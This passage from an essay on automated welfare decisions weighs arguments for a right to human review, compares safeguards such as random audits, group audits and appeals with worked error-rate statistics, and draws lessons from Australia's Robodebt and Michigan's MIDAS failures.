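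Huq doubts that people and machines differ so sharply, since software can receive evidence about the individual and an officer may rely on a generalisation about gamblers. A defender of Binns could answer that more facts don't help if the software still treats the roofer as an instance of a pattern. But if Binns is right, an officer who starts from a score and departs from it in 1% of cases hardly provides individual justice. His argument is a better reason to let officers decide hardship cases themselves, perhaps with software that only gathers the facts, than to have them review scores.

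Huq examines several grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and the person's interest in being heard, and finds that none justifies a general right. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", to address concerns about discrimination, privacy and due process. Estimates are calibrated in the statistical sense if they match what happens across a group, as in the earlier example of applicants with a 15% risk of eviction. Calibration is a weak guarantee by itself, since software that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

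Huq also limits the argument to predictions with enough past data and a measurable result, and considers machines unsuitable for decisions with ethical or normative components. A machine may be suitable for predicting the risk of eviction, but not for deciding how much gambling should count against an injured tenant. Huq's position is therefore close to Green's on the central question in a hardship case.

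For high-stakes decisions, some researchers who study how people supervise machines would generally let software replace a person only on tasks, or parts of tasks, that it does clearly better than a skilled person. They worry most about systems that are usually right, because people stop checking them. Complacency does almost no harm when a system is nearly perfect, and people stay alert when it is plainly unreliable. These researchers would automate only the parts of a decision that software does almost perfectly and leave the person with real work on the rest.

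People using unreliable software may be less alert than they expect. In the heart-sound trial, few physicians remarked that the AI had got worse. Dividing the decision still makes sense for the hardship agency. Software could copy figures from bank statements while officers decide how much weight to give them. The threshold can't be used to decide who should weigh the figures, because there is no test of who does it better.

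### What each safeguard can find

An agency that gives up checking every case has several alternatives, which deal with different errors.

| Safeguard | What it can find or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of results across groups | Stand-ins for forbidden factors, and unwritten rules that exclude a group | A wrong fact in one file, or a fault that affects all groups alike |
| Random sample decided afresh | Common errors of fact and law, in grants as well as refusals | Rare faults, and whether the weights are right |
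| Appeal | Facts that the applicant knows and the software lacks | Wrong grants, and people who don't appeal |
| Automated checks | Values that conflict with documents, and use of excluded factors | Facts that nobody recorded, and mistakes that both programs share |
| Fixed rules instead of discretion | Disputes about weights, which become checkable errors | Circumstances that the rule-makers did not foresee |
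| Full automation with appeal | Bad overrides | Whatever appeals miss |
| No automation | Faults that software repeats in thousands of cases | Differences between officers |

Appeals use the best source of private information, the person affected. The roofer knows better than any officer whether the partner has moved out. But, as Green points out, a right to human intervention requires people to ask for help after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means or the knowledge. The agency can reduce this problem by writing to everyone it intends to refuse, listing the facts it has used, and asking for corrections before it decides. The roofer would immediately notice the partner's wage on the list. The agency must not treat silence as agreement, because some people will never open the letter.

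The agency would have time for this if it stopped reviewing every file. Its two officers together have 3,000 hours a year. After spending 225 of them on a random sample, they could still give 45 minutes each to 3,700 people who disputed a refusal. If the agency refuses 10,000 people a year, 37% of them could get a proper review.

Fixed rules, such as points for debts, illness and dependants, would make the work even easier to check. But hardship grants exist for cases that such rules miss, so the agency would probably need to allow exceptions and decide who may use them.

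### An audit of 300 cases

For a random audit, the agency might draw 300 of the year's 20,000 decisions. Without first seeing the system's recommendation, experienced officers would check the facts against the original documents, make any necessary phone calls and apply the rules again. At 45 minutes a case, this takes 225 hours.

If they find no checkable error, the true error rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row is

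0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 4.9%

so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the agency would need 3,000 cases without an error.

A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 200 wrong decisions a year. The limit also holds only if the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they overlook a fifth of them, the limit rises to 1.25%. If they find three errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

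The sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the software wrongly refuses 40 applicants a year because it misreads one kind of pension, the sample of 300 has a 55% chance of including none of them. The agency should therefore take extra samples from unusual types of case. Auditors should record disagreements about weights separately, since a clean audit gives no information about them.

### A pattern that no single file shows

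Suppose the agency has made 10,000 decisions, 5,000 about applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The software recommended grants to 50% of the first group and 46% of the second. If the groups had the same needs and the software treated them alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

An officer could not see this difference between the groups in any one file. The second group received 2,700 refusals, about 200 more than it would have received at the first group's rate, but nothing identifies which refusals those are. An officer's whole caseload would not show the difference either. If twenty officers shared the work, each would have about 250 applicants from each group and see around 125 recommended grants in the first and 115 in the second, a gap that chance alone often produces.

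The gap helps the agency decide where to look, but it doesn't prove bias, because the second group might have less need on average. The agency could compare applicants with similar incomes and debts, or change only the postcode in copies of old files and run the software again. If some refusals became grants, the software would be using the postcode, perhaps as a stand-in for ethnicity. The agency also needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, which it may not record.

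A group audit can also show whether the software refuses almost every injured applicant who has gambled. An auditor can't say whether that is too harsh, but the agency's policymakers can decide whether they want such a rule.

### Which safeguard would have caught Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose staff had targets for issuing debt notices, relied on a mistaken way of estimating income. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but tax records covered longer periods. The scheme often divided a year's income by 26 and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight.

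Suppose a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly declared no income while on benefits for the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would calculate that the person had failed to declare A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. A reviewer who compared the notice with the tax record would find that the annual income was right and had been divided correctly. A second program that repeated the calculation would get the same result.

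A reviewer with the payslips would have seen the mistake, but under the scheme, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, and these were often years old. Each correction would also have cancelled only one debt, without changing the method. Reassessing a random sample of cases using payslips would have exposed the problem quickly, because averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary.

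Appeals exposed the flaw from 2017, as members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings, but it kept using averaging until November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. Appeals are therefore not enough unless somebody has a duty to apply the result to everyone in the same position.

Institutional oversight could have stopped the scheme earliest, because the fault was in the design. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. A written justification kept inside the government might have changed nothing, because the government already had that advice. Green's second stage, in which outsiders read the justification before the system starts, would have given welfare lawyers a chance to object before the first notice went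 out.

Michigan had a similar failure with MIDAS, a system that accused people of unemployment fraud. Crootof and colleagues recount that it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often no longer checked, and began taking wages and tax refunds from those who didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The reviewers may have helped, or may have had easier cases, but a 44% error rate is indefensible either way. At that rate, the chance that ten random cases contain no mistake is 0.56<sup>10</sup>, or 0.3%, so an audit of ten files would almost certainly have found at least one. Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

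### Questions to ask, in order

A hardship decision combines facts officers can check with weights they cannot check, so an agency should ask these questions about each part of a decision separately.

1. Would this use be wrong even if the system never made a mistake? If so, the agency should not use it.
2. Can lawmakers or the agency say in advance how much each factor counts? If they can, they should adopt a fixed rule, let software apply it and check the facts, as with a speeding fine.
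3. If they can't, does a later outcome or some other independent test show whether a decision was right? If not, people should do the weighing, and the software should only gather and check facts. The agency can still measure how often its officers disagree.
4. On that test, does the software do better than the people who would otherwise decide? If it doesn't, it should not make recommendations unless a trial shows that they improve people's decisions.
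5. Do reviewers have relevant facts that the software lacks, and time to look for them? If not, the agency should automate the decision where the law allows, tell applicants which facts it used, and move its staff to appeals and random samples.
6. Are more than half of the reviewers' overrides right, or enough of them once the agency has allowed for which mistake is worse? It should keep review for the kinds of file where they are. For the rest, reviewers could record what they know so that the software can use it.
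7. Could the system wrong a group without any single decision looking wrong? Almost any system that scores people could, so the agency should audit results across groups whatever its other answers.
8. Who must suspend the system and reopen old cases when an audit or an appeal reveals a fault? An agency that can't name this person is not ready to switch the system on.
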